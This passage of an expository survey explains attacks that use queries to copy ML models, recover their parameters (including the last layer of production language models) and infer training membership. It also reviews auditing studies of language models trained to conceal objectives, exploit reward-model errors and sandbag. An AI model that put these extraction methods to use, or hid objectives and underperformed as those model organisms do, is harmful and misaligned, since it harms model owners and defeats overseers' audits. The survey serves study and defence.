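An attacker who knew the relevant range would need only two points in every case. One who doesn't know it has to learn the whole boundary, including the parts that neither they nor the target's owner cares about. In the first case, however, this attacker loses nothing, because they learn as much about $\alpha$ from a point at $x = 10$ as from a point at $x = 50$. How much an attacker loses by not knowing the range therefore depends on whether they can infer the target's behaviour on relevant inputs from its behaviour on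 irrelevant ones.

If irrelevant inputs reveal nothing, a query helps only when its input is relevant. Shafran and colleagues estimate the chance of this for random queries to two real models. They put it at 0.00001% for a model that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.01% for a version of the language model BERT trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An attacker would need about ten million random pictures, or ten thousand random texts, to get one useful query on average.

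These numbers depend heavily on how Shafran and colleagues measured them. They divided the target's logits by 2, which lowers its confidence, and counted an input as in-distribution if the resulting confidence was above 90%. Without that division, 59% of the random pictures and 45% of the random texts counted as in-distribution. With it, a ten-class target must have an original confidence above about 99.9% for a picture to pass, assuming the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally.

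Neither version of the test checks whether a picture looks like a photograph. Random pixels almost never do, however confident the target is, so the real chance of drawing a CIFAR-like picture is surely far below one in ten million. But the attacker only needs answers that help train the copy, not photographs. The researchers tested directly how much different queries help.

### Copies made with part of the training set

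Shafran and colleagues gave the attacker a random share of the target's own training set, had the target score those examples, and trained a copy on the results. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, 10% of the training set | 79.21 | 77.85 |
| Copy, 50% of the training set | 92.09 | 81.94 |
| Target | 95.54 | 83.64 |

They then let the attacker add queries from other sources. Most of these attackers could send as many queries in total as the training set had examples, but those using the generator of Truong and colleagues could send 20 million. On CIFAR-10, the extra queries improved the copy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training set, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

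An attacker with 1% of CIFAR-10 has only 500 training pictures. The next table gives the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when the attacker filled the rest of the budget with random noise or with house numbers from SVHN.

| Attacker's queries | Target returns labels | Target returns full scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the training set, plus noise | 26.43 | 47.24 |
| 1% of the training set, plus house numbers | 68.14 | 75.33 |
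| 10% of the training set, plus noise | 81.31 | 82.56 |

Pictures of house numbers were surprisingly good queries for copying a classifier of animals and vehicles. An attacker with 10% of the training set did even better, although the other queries were noise. The noise added only about three points to the 79.21% that the copy had reached without it. Full scores helped the attacker with 500 real pictures and noise much more than the one with 5,000, adding 21 points rather than about one.

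Some models were easier to copy. For SVHN, and for film reviews that the target sorts into positive and negative, 5% of the training set was enough for a successful copy. The target's size made little difference. Shafran and colleagues also copied a classifier of 200 bird species, much like the bird service, using ImageNet pictures as the extra queries. The pictures improved the copy when the attacker had few of the original bird photographs, though they helped more with classifiers of indoor scenes and everyday objects.

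These experiments can't separate the value of having the training records from the value of knowing their distribution, because the attacker's examples always came from the target's own training set and so provided both. Shafran and colleagues suggest that fresh samples from the same distribution might work equally well but didn't test this. They also measured only accuracy, not fidelity.

### Making the irrelevant answers useless

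The house numbers might have helped because the target's answers to them reveal something about its boundaries among animals and vehicles, as answers on the outer parts of the line do in the first version of the example. To test this, Shafran and colleagues added a module that gives false answers to inputs that seem unlike the training data.

The altered target handles each query in three steps:

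1. Compute the original model's confidence, again with the logits divided by 2.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, return the original answer.
3. Otherwise, find the nearest of several reference points and return plausible scores for a class that has been shuffled, so that similar inputs tend to get the same wrong class.

The false answers look much like real ones, and a copy can learn them. In a test with house numbers, the copy matched them more often than chance, so it had used some of its capacity on boundaries that don't matter.

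The extra queries were much less useful against the altered target. The copies' accuracy often fell to about what the attacker could reach with the training examples alone, and sometimes lower. The effect was weaker on MNLI when the attacker sent Wikipedia sentences or strings of real words. These queries share much of their vocabulary with the genuine examples, so the target was often confident about them and the module left its answers unchanged.

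However, the module also gave false answers to genuine inputs. The table shows the effect on the CIFAR-10 target.

| Confidence threshold | Genuine test pictures sent to the false-answer module | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% |

At the higher thresholds, the attacker may therefore have received false answers about some of their real pictures too, which would lower the copy's accuracy for a reason unrelated to the house numbers or noise. The problem is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the attacker's pictures came from the training set and models are usually more confident about those. The experiment still supports the explanation that irrelevant queries help by revealing the relevant boundary, but the size of the drop isn't a clean measure of how much they reveal. Shafran and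 colleagues present the module as a test of their hypothesis and say explicitly that it isn't a defence.

The evidence also comes from classifiers trained on fairly small public benchmarks. A company's private data may be much harder to replace. Jagielski and colleagues, for instance, attacked a model trained on a billion proprietary images by querying it with part of a public set of 1.3 million.

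### When copying is cheaper than training

A thief who only wants a working classifier has no reason to copy one unless it costs less than training one from scratch. Leaving out the cost of computing, Shafran and colleagues say that copying pays if

$$n_a(\ell_a + c_a) < n(\ell + c),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples the owner used, $\ell$ is the price of a label and $c$ is the cost of collecting an example. The symbols with the subscript $a$ are the same quantities for the attacker, whose price per label is the price of a query.

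They apply this to CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 pictures including its test set. They treat collection as free, because anyone can scrape such pictures from the web, and estimate that labelling them all would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. Using the higher figure, they work out the highest price per query at which copying would still pay:

- With 20 million generated queries, the attacker breaks even at $0.00012 per query.
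- With 3,000 in-distribution pictures, the attacker breaks even at $0.80 per query.

At real prices, the larger attack usually costs more than labelling the pictures. Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries is 20 times the first break-even price. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list a Microsoft price of $0.0005 per query, at which the attack would cost $10,000, and an Amazon price of $0.0001, at which it would cost $2,000. The Amazon total is slightly less than the cost of labelling, but Amazon's service didn't offer neural networks.

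The comparison favors the smaller attack, because the two attacks don't produce equally good copies. Its 3,000 pictures are 5% of the dataset, and even with 10% of the training set the copy reached only 79.21% accuracy. Truong and colleagues used generated queries to make a copy that reached 88.1%. Neither copy is as good as the classifier the owner gets for $2,400.

Someone who already has 3,000 suitable pictures could also pay people to label them, so Shafran and colleagues compared copies trained on the pictures' true labels with copies trained on the target's labels or full scores. All three kinds of copy did about equally well, and with 30% of the training set they also learned at about the same speed. Full scores gave some advantage when the attacker had only 5%. For an attacker with plenty of in-distribution data, the target is little more than a source of labels, which the paper calls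 a "labeling oracle".

The attacker should then compare the target's price with what other labellers charge. At Amazon's $0.04 per label, 3,000 labels cost $120, while 3,000 queries at Clarifai's 2018 price cost $7.20. The target can therefore still be cheaper, provided it does the task the attacker wants. The saving could be far larger for medical images, which only specialists can label, although the attacker would first have to obtain the images.

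### Finding a rare behaviour

The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to find an unusual behaviour and has no interest in copying the model. Suppose a model shows some behaviour on a fraction $p$ of inputs. If an investigator sends $n$ independent random queries, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For small $p$, the investigator needs about $3/p$ queries for a 95% chance of at least one success. With $1/p$ queries the chance is only 63%, so even ten million random pictures would often fail to include any of Shafran and colleagues' in-distribution inputs.

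The fraction $p$ depends on where the queries come from. Suppose the bird service misidentifies any bird with a ring on its leg, and one user photograph in 2,000 shows such a bird. An investigator with a sample of the users' photographs needs about 6,000 for a 95% chance of finding the fault. If one web photograph in 20,000 shows a ringed bird, an investigator who uses web photographs needs about 60,000. Someone who looks through the training data may notice that it contains no ringed birds and find the fault with a single query.

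An investigator who finds no fault learns only about the distribution they sampled. If they test 6,000 randomly sampled web photographs and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that any fault affects fewer than about one web photograph in 2,000, but it could still affect far more of the users' photographs. An investigator can do better than random sampling if some of the model's answers show that they are getting close. But if a language model misbehaves only when a message contains an exact phrase, trying a nearly correct phrase may reveal nothing.

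### Data, weights and queries in audits

People who audit language models for hidden flaws face this problem too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied it through a game. One team trained a language model to exploit known errors in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four other teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the language model.

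The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the three teams' success largely to samples of the training data.

The design can't confirm this, because every team had either both the training data and the weights or neither. Only one team was limited to queries, so chance or differences in skill could also explain the result. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) replayed the game with AI agents that had access to both the data and the weights. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that combined many agents' findings found it 42% of the time. The paper describes both searching the training data and using tools that read the model's internals as key to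 winning.

A later study, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), varied access to the data without giving anyone the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a language model, meaning train it further on their own data. In the study, an AI auditor had to decide whether a customer had made such a model harmful. The researchers ran the auditor 20 times with each set of tools on each of eight harmful models and five harmless ones.

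The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the auditor assigns a higher risk score to a harmful model than to a harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of harmful models that the auditor caught at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| What the auditor could use | AUROC | Harmful models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Its own queries | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| A fixed set of 330 harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
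| The fine-tuning data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| The data and its own queries | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| The data, its own queries and harmful requests adapted to the data | 0.865 | 47.7% |

Looking at the training data helped the auditor far more than querying the model without it. Some of the harmful models behaved normally unless a request had a particular form, and the auditor could often learn that form from the training examples. Queries were then useful for checking its suspicions. With all the tools, including one that summarised the whole dataset and one that ran code, the auditor caught 56.2% of the harmful models.

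The auditor did slightly worse with both the data and queries than with the data alone. One reason may be that an auditor who asks enough questions also finds small faults in harmless models, since even innocent fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. The auditor's judgement also varied a lot between attempts. When Egler and colleagues had another auditor review ten separate audits that used the data and queries, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect how well the auditor used its tools.

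Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) make the opposite comparison, with access to the model's internals but not its training data. They trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them, then asked an AI investigator to identify each model's hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best query-only tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. None of the tools that read or changed the target's internals did as well, although some helped with certain models.

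Together, these two studies suggest that the data contributed more than the weights in Marks and colleagues' game. But the studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested auditors with all four combinations of access to data and weights on the same model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, vary several resources together, but by "data" they mean the number of queries. They mention access to training data only as something others could add to their method.

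Their results also show that access to internals can help a great deal with some tasks. They trained detectors to recognise when a language model was lying. A detector that saw 100 conversations and one internal layer did slightly better than one that saw 3,000 conversations without any internals (AUROC 0.92 versus 0.90). But the detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lies that weren't in their training examples. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and adding more of the original examples often made performance on the new lies worse. An auditor with the wrong kinds of examples may therefore not be able to compensate by collecting more of them.

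Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, that the right examples matter. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of models that had learned to underperform, but training on other tests did not.

Auditors who can only query a language model can sometimes learn from its outputs what its training data looked like. One of the *AuditBench* models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An investigator is unlikely to discover this by chance, because few would think to claim to work there. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator a tool that has the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated people from different companies.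 With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

The query-only tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved the investigator's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, among models with planted biases, query-only audits succeeded more often on those that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

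## Recovering parameters when the training data does not matter

An attacker can find a lender's threshold quickly because they know the lender uses only one, and the same approach works on more complicated models. If an attacker knows the formula that turns inputs into outputs but not the numbers in it, each answer gives them an equation for those numbers. With enough independent equations, they can solve for every number.

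The inputs can be nonsense, because the formula applies to every input. The attacker doesn't need the training distribution $D$ to judge the copy either, since a copy with the right parameters is functionally equivalent to the target.

### Logistic regression

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions. For an input $x$ with $d$ features, it returns the probability

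$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},$$

where the $d$ weights in $w$ and the bias $b$ are secret. The attacker can undo the curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b.$$

Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ queries are enough to find them if no equation follows from the others. Suppose a model has two features, with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0.5$.

| Query | Score returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
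|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

Subtracting the first equation from each of the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. If the features are an applicant's income and age, the first query describes a newborn with no income. The lender's records surely contain no such applicant, but the model's answer is as useful as any other for recovering the parameters.

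Tramèr and colleagues extracted a series of these models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every test input, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion. At Google's price at the time, each attack would have cost less than $0.10. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so extracting a model takes the same number of queries whether it was trained on a thousand records or a billion.

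The method also works with more than two classes. The researchers tested it on Amazon's prediction service with models they had trained in their own accounts. Recovering the 650 parameters of a handwritten digit classifier took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07.

The attacker can't directly solve the equations that neural networks give, so they adjust the copy's parameters until its scores match the target's. This is close to extraction by imitation, except that the copy has exactly the target's form and the queries are random. For a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96% of test records.

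### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of questions about the input, such as whether the applicant is over 40, and ends at a leaf that holds a label and a confidence score. The score is constant within a leaf and jumps between leaves, so it gives the attacker no equations to solve. But scores often have so many digits that the label and score together identify the leaf, much like a serial number. Tramèr and colleagues used this in their path-finding attack:

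1. Send a random input and note which leaf it reaches.
2. Take one numeric feature and try its lowest and highest values. If the leaf changes, use binary search to find the thresholds in between.
3. For a feature with a fixed list of values, such as colour, try each value.
4. Repeat for the other features, then start again from an input that reached a new leaf. Stop when no new leaves turn up.

In this way the attacker learns the conditions that lead to each leaf. The researchers set up a tree with 26 leaves on BigML, a service that let owners charge for predictions, then used 1,722 queries from another account to extract an exact copy.

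The attack needed only 1,150 queries when it left some features blank. If a query lacks the feature that a node tests, BigML's tree stops there and returns the score for that node, so an attacker can map the tree from the top down. Leaving features blank also helps when many leaves have the same label and score. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The basic attack missed part of that tree and reached 92.45% agreement on test records, while the version with blanks reached 100%.

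### Where a ReLU network bends

A ReLU network has many more parameters, but its structure lets the attacker separate them. Each neuron outputs $\max(0, w\cdot x+b)$, which is flat on one side of the surface $w\cdot x+b=0$ and rises linearly on the other. A network of these neurons is piecewise linear, meaning its output follows a straight line until some neuron switches on or off, and then bends. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) showed how to recover the parameters from these bends.

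Take a network with a single neuron,

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5).$$

The attacker keeps $x_2$ at 0 and raises $x_1$. The output stays at 0 until $x_1=-0.25$ and then rises with slope 6. The attacker also measures the slope along $x_2$, which jumps from 0 to −3 at the bend. The two jumps, 6 and −3, are the neuron's incoming weights, 2 and −1, multiplied by its outgoing weight, 3. The position of the bend gives the bias, since $2(-0.25)+b=0$ means $b=0.5$. The attacker can't separate the factor of 3 from the incoming weights, but this rescaling doesn't affect the network's output.

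Neurons that don't switch at this point contribute the same slope on both sides of the bend, so they cancel out of the measurement. But the attacker can't tell from the bend alone which side is the "on" side, because $\max(0,t)$ and $\max(0,-t)$ bend at the same place by the same amount and differ only by the straight line $t$, which the rest of the network could have produced. The attacker therefore learns each neuron's weights up to a common sign and has to work out the sign separately.

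Once they know the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input. They then treat the remaining layers as a smaller network and repeat the process one layer at a time. The last layer has no bends, so they can find its parameters by solving linear equations.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a digit-reading network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. Over all inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1, the copy's output differed from the target's by at most about 0.00000003. For a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters, the largest difference was below a trillionth. The method doesn't depend on how the network got its parameters, so it doesn't matter what data the network was trained on, or whether it was trained at all.

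### Deeper networks

The 2020 attack found the signs by trying combinations, which takes twice as long for each extra neuron in a layer. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced this step with one whose running time grows much more slowly. They reported extracting a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

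*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that this experiment assumed the attacker had already recovered the weights up to sign, which the 2020 method fails to do in practice beyond the third layer. The paper traces the failure to two problems. First, bends caused by deeper neurons can look as if they came from the layer under attack. Second, if a neuron in the previous layer is off at the bends the attacker has found for a target neuron, the attacker cannot use those bends to recover the weight connecting the two.

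With fixes for both, they ran the first complete attack whose resource use doesn't grow exponentially. Against a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, it took about 930 million queries and recovered 99.9% of the weights that affect the output. This percentage overstates the attack's success, because about 98% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The few weights it missed affected the output on 27% of the inputs in the search region. When each layer had 16 neurons, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

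*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) also found depth a serious obstacle, even when the attacker had access to gradients, hidden values and the target's own parameters. On the largest network, the attack recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer with ordinary ReLU, but 51 to 57 of them with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. This is probably because an ordinary ReLU neuron passes on no information while it is off.

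### Recovering weights from labels

With hard labels, the attacker can't measure the output's slope but can locate the decision boundary precisely by binary search. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle where a neuron switches on or off. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses these angles in place of bends in the output.

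Let $v$ and $v'$ be normals to the boundary on the two sides of such a join. If a first-layer neuron caused the join, then $v$ and $v'$, when scaled correctly, differ by a multiple of that neuron's weight vector $w$. Labels don't determine the correct scaling, but $w$ must still lie in the plane that contains $v$ and $v'$. A second join caused by the same neuron gives another plane, and the two planes normally intersect in a single line, which determines $w$ up to scale and sign.

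The attacker still has to find the sign. In the 2024 method, the attacker follows the boundary from each join and measures the distance until a later neuron switches, which is slow and error-prone with real queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, determine the sign without extra queries. A neuron's weights help set the boundary's direction only on the side where the neuron is on, so over many joins, the angle between the weights and the boundary's direction varies more on that side. With accurate values for the other parameters, 50 joins per neuron gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 neurons.

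Ito and colleagues then carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep ReLU networks. An earlier demonstration used an artificial network whose specially chosen weights made the signs much easier to find. The table compares the complete attacks.

| Attack | API returns | Hidden layers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Exact score | 1 of 128 neurons | 3 million | Largest output error about 0.00000003 |
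| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | Exact scores | 8 of 8 neurons | 930 million | Output within 0.04% on 73% of the search region |
| Ito and colleagues | Label | 4 of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | 98.5% agreement on random inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Label | 6 of 16 neurons | 106 billion | 99.9% agreement on random inputs |

The label-only attacks used nearly all their queries to find joins and measure the boundary around them, at about 265,000 queries per join. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the four-layer attack would cost about $2.7 million and the six-layer attack about $53 million. The smaller target has about 13,500 weights and classifies handwritten digits, which anyone can train a network to do for almost nothing.

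The training distribution also matters when a copy is incomplete. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise and left out neurons that noise activates at most 1% of the time, some of which may respond to real digits. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues searched a region in which each pixel value ranges from −1,000 to 1,000, and actual images fill only a tiny fraction of it. An attacker can't tell from either the 98.5% or the 73% how the copy would do on the inputs they care about.

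Depth can also make the number of queries grow exponentially. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same three researchers show that this growth comes from neurons that are always on and so never create a join. They recover these neurons' weights through their effect on the next layer.

### Precision and architecture

These attacks depend on very small differences. If the attacker measures a slope over a small step $\delta$ and the output is off by $\eta$, the slope can be off by about $\eta/\delta$. A larger step reduces this error but may cross another bend. Errors in one layer also carry over to the next, since the attacker uses the recovered layers to analyse the deeper ones.

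A service that rounds its scores makes $\eta$ larger. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on multiclass logistic regression. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. In the two-feature example, rounding the scores to two places would change the recovered weights from 2 and −1 to 1.95 and −0.98. Small networks with bends are more sensitive to rounding, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) notes that rounding alone can't generally prevent extraction, because attacks now work with labels alone. It also breaks TraintoDefend, a defence that trains the network so that its parameters are hard to extract.

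Low precision inside the network is a bigger obstacle. Even the label-only attacks rely on the target calculating with high precision, usually 64 bits per number, so that its decision boundary is smooth enough to measure. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), these attacks don't apply to the larger convolutional networks it studies, which calculate with 16 bits. Many networks in practical use run at 16 bits or fewer, so low precision probably protects more of them than any deliberate defence does.

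The attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovers a convolutional network's design from the same queries as its weights. A convolutional neuron's recovered weights are zero outside its small patch of the image, so a 5 by 5 block of nonzero weights means a 5 by 5 filter. The distance between neighbouring blocks shows how far the filter moves at each step. The method identified the design of every network tested, using either scores or labels, but all the networks were small, with two or three convolutional layers.

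*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the attacks to networks with neurons whose slope for negative values is a trained parameter. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the calculations in label-only attacks by several orders of magnitude, including for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

### The last layer of a language model

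These methods don't work on language models, which take words instead of numbers that an attacker can change slightly, contain components the attacks can't handle, and are much larger. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore started from the model's output end in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. It first condenses the text so far into a hidden vector $v$ with $h$ numbers, and its last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $l$ tokens:

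$$z = Wv.$$

The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than the length $h$ of the hidden vector. In LLaMA 65B, for example, $l = 32{,}000$ and $h = 8{,}192$. The logits can therefore vary in at most $h$ independent ways, and an attacker can count those ways.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, $(v_1, v_2)$, and its logits are $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_1+v_2$ and $2v_1-v_2$. One prompt gives the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and another gives (3, 1, 4, 5). A third gives (4, 3, 7, 5), which is the sum of the first two. Every further prompt the attacker tries also gives a linear combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

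For a real model, the attacker sends more than $h$ random prompts and stacks the answers in a matrix $Q$. The rank of $Q$, the number of independent answers, equals $h$ unless the prompts or the last layer leave some dimensions unused. Because of rounding errors, no answer is an exact combination of the others, so the attacker computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction. The number of singular values before a sudden drop is the estimate of $h$. In tests on six public models, the estimate was within one of $h$ for five. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

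The same calculation recovers the last layer up to a linear transformation. It returns $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible $h \times h$ matrix. Outputs alone can't determine $G$, since

$$Wv = (WG)(G^{-1}v),$$

and a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}v$ would give identical answers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how the attacker can narrow this down. Many models scale their hidden vectors so that they lie on a sphere, which puts the logits on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. By fitting its shape, the attacker can reduce the uncertainty to a rotation or reflection.

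Commercial APIs didn't return full logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias to a few tokens at a time to push them into the top group, then compare their log-probabilities with that of a reference token in the same response. Subtracting the bias gave the differences between the original logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave a complete set of differences for one prompt.

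Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20, showing that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the exact size of the hidden vectors for under $200 and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand and confirmed that it had worked. Both OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

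The hidden width gives a rough idea of a model's size, which companies often keep secret. But the last layer is only a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. An attacker who has only this layer still can't produce the hidden vectors it takes as input.

### What the parameters reveal about the training data

Even a complete set of parameters rarely contains the training data. The two-feature logistic regression has three parameters, and many collections of loan records would produce the same three. An attacker who recovers them can predict every decision the lender's model will make but can't use them to list any past applicants.

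Some models do store training records in their parameters. Kernel logistic regression scores an input by comparing it with selected training examples, so the examples are among the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues attacked such a model, built on 20 images of handwritten digits, by solving 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns. They started from random values and recovered images that closely resembled the originals. None of the commercial services they looked at offered this type of model.

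Parameters can also reveal facts about the training data as a whole. By default, Amazon's service sorted each numeric feature's values into bins that held equal numbers of training records. To extract these models, the researchers had to find the edges of the bins, which showed how the training values were distributed.

Extracting a model's parameters first also reduces the number of queries needed for model inversion. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face recogniser with 412,160 parameters, trained on photographs of 40 people. They then ran inversion on the copy and reconstructed a recognisable face for each person. Inverting the original model through its API would have taken about 800,000 queries.

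## Learning about the unknown training data from outputs

The reconstructed faces came from a model that the attacker had already copied, but an attacker can also learn about the training data from a model's ordinary outputs. Someone who copies the bird service can check the copy by comparing its answers with the original's. Guesses about which photographs the company used are harder to check, because the attacker normally has no list to compare them with.

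### Why outputs depend on the training records

Suppose a photographer suspects that the bird company trained on one of her pictures. She uploads it, and the service returns the right species with a score of 0.99. A similar picture that she has never published gets 0.80. Attackers usually express such scores as a loss,

$$\ell(x,y) = -\ln f_y(x),$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the model's score for the correct class. The two losses are 0.01 and 0.22. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the training records, so those records tend to have lower losses than new ones. The gap is widest when the model is overfitted, which means that it does much better on its training records than on others.

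The simplest form of membership inference flags every record whose loss falls below a threshold. But a photograph can also have a low loss because it's easy to classify. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the threshold on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using equal numbers of members (training records) and non-members. It was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, only 48% were members, slightly worse than guessing. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members. The photographer can therefore use the threshold to learn that the company probably didn't use her picture, but not to learn that it did.

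### Shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced a way to learn what membership looks like. The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target but have training sets that the attacker knows:

1. Gather records in the same format as the target's.
2. Train several shadow models, each on part of these records, if possible with the same commercial service that trained the target.
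3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of others. Label the answers "in" or "out".
4. Train an attack model to tell "in" answers from "out" answers.
5. Query the target with the record in question and give its answer to the attack model.

Step 1 requires data like the target's, which the attacker may not have. Shokri and colleagues tried three substitutes. One, for an attacker who knows only general statistics such as the share of shoppers who buy each product, is a set of records with every feature drawn at random from those statistics. Another is an imperfect version of the data, which the researchers simulated by changing 10% or 20% of the features in real records.

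An attacker who has neither similar data nor statistics about the training data can use the target model to make synthetic records. They start with a random record, change some of its features, and keep the change unless the model's confidence in a chosen class falls. Once that confidence is high enough, they add the record to the data used to train shadow models, which imitate the target. Shokri and colleagues needed an average of 156 queries per record, so the 30,000 records they made would have taken about 4.7 million queries. They warn that this search may fail for high-resolution photographs because there are too many possible images to explore.

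They tested the substitutes on models trained by Google's prediction service. One model sorted shoppers into 100 types by their purchases, and the other sorted people into 30 types by the places they visited. Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, and recall is the share of members that the attack flags. Half of the tested records were members, so random guessing gives a precision of 50%.

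| Target | Shadow data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Real records from the same population | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| Purchases | Records made by querying the target | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Purchases | Records drawn from general statistics | 79.5% | 99.1% |
| Locations | Real records from the same population | 67.8% | 98% |
| Locations | Real records with 10% of features changed | 66.6% | 99% |
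| Locations | Real records with 20% of features changed | 61.3% | 100% |

The paper's summary gives the accuracy of the attack with fully synthetic data as 90%, but that figure seems to be the precision. The attack missed almost half of the members, so its overall accuracy works out to about 73%. Its precision was below 10% for a few rare types of shopper, because the target's training data included too few of them for the search to produce good examples.

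The target's overfitting matters at least as much as the source of the shadow data. The purchase model correctly classified 99.9% of its training records and 65.9% of new ones. When Shokri and colleagues had Google train a model on the same kind of data with only two types of shopper, it correctly classified 98.4% of new records, and the attack's precision fell to 50.5% even with real shadow data.

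### Attacks without similar data

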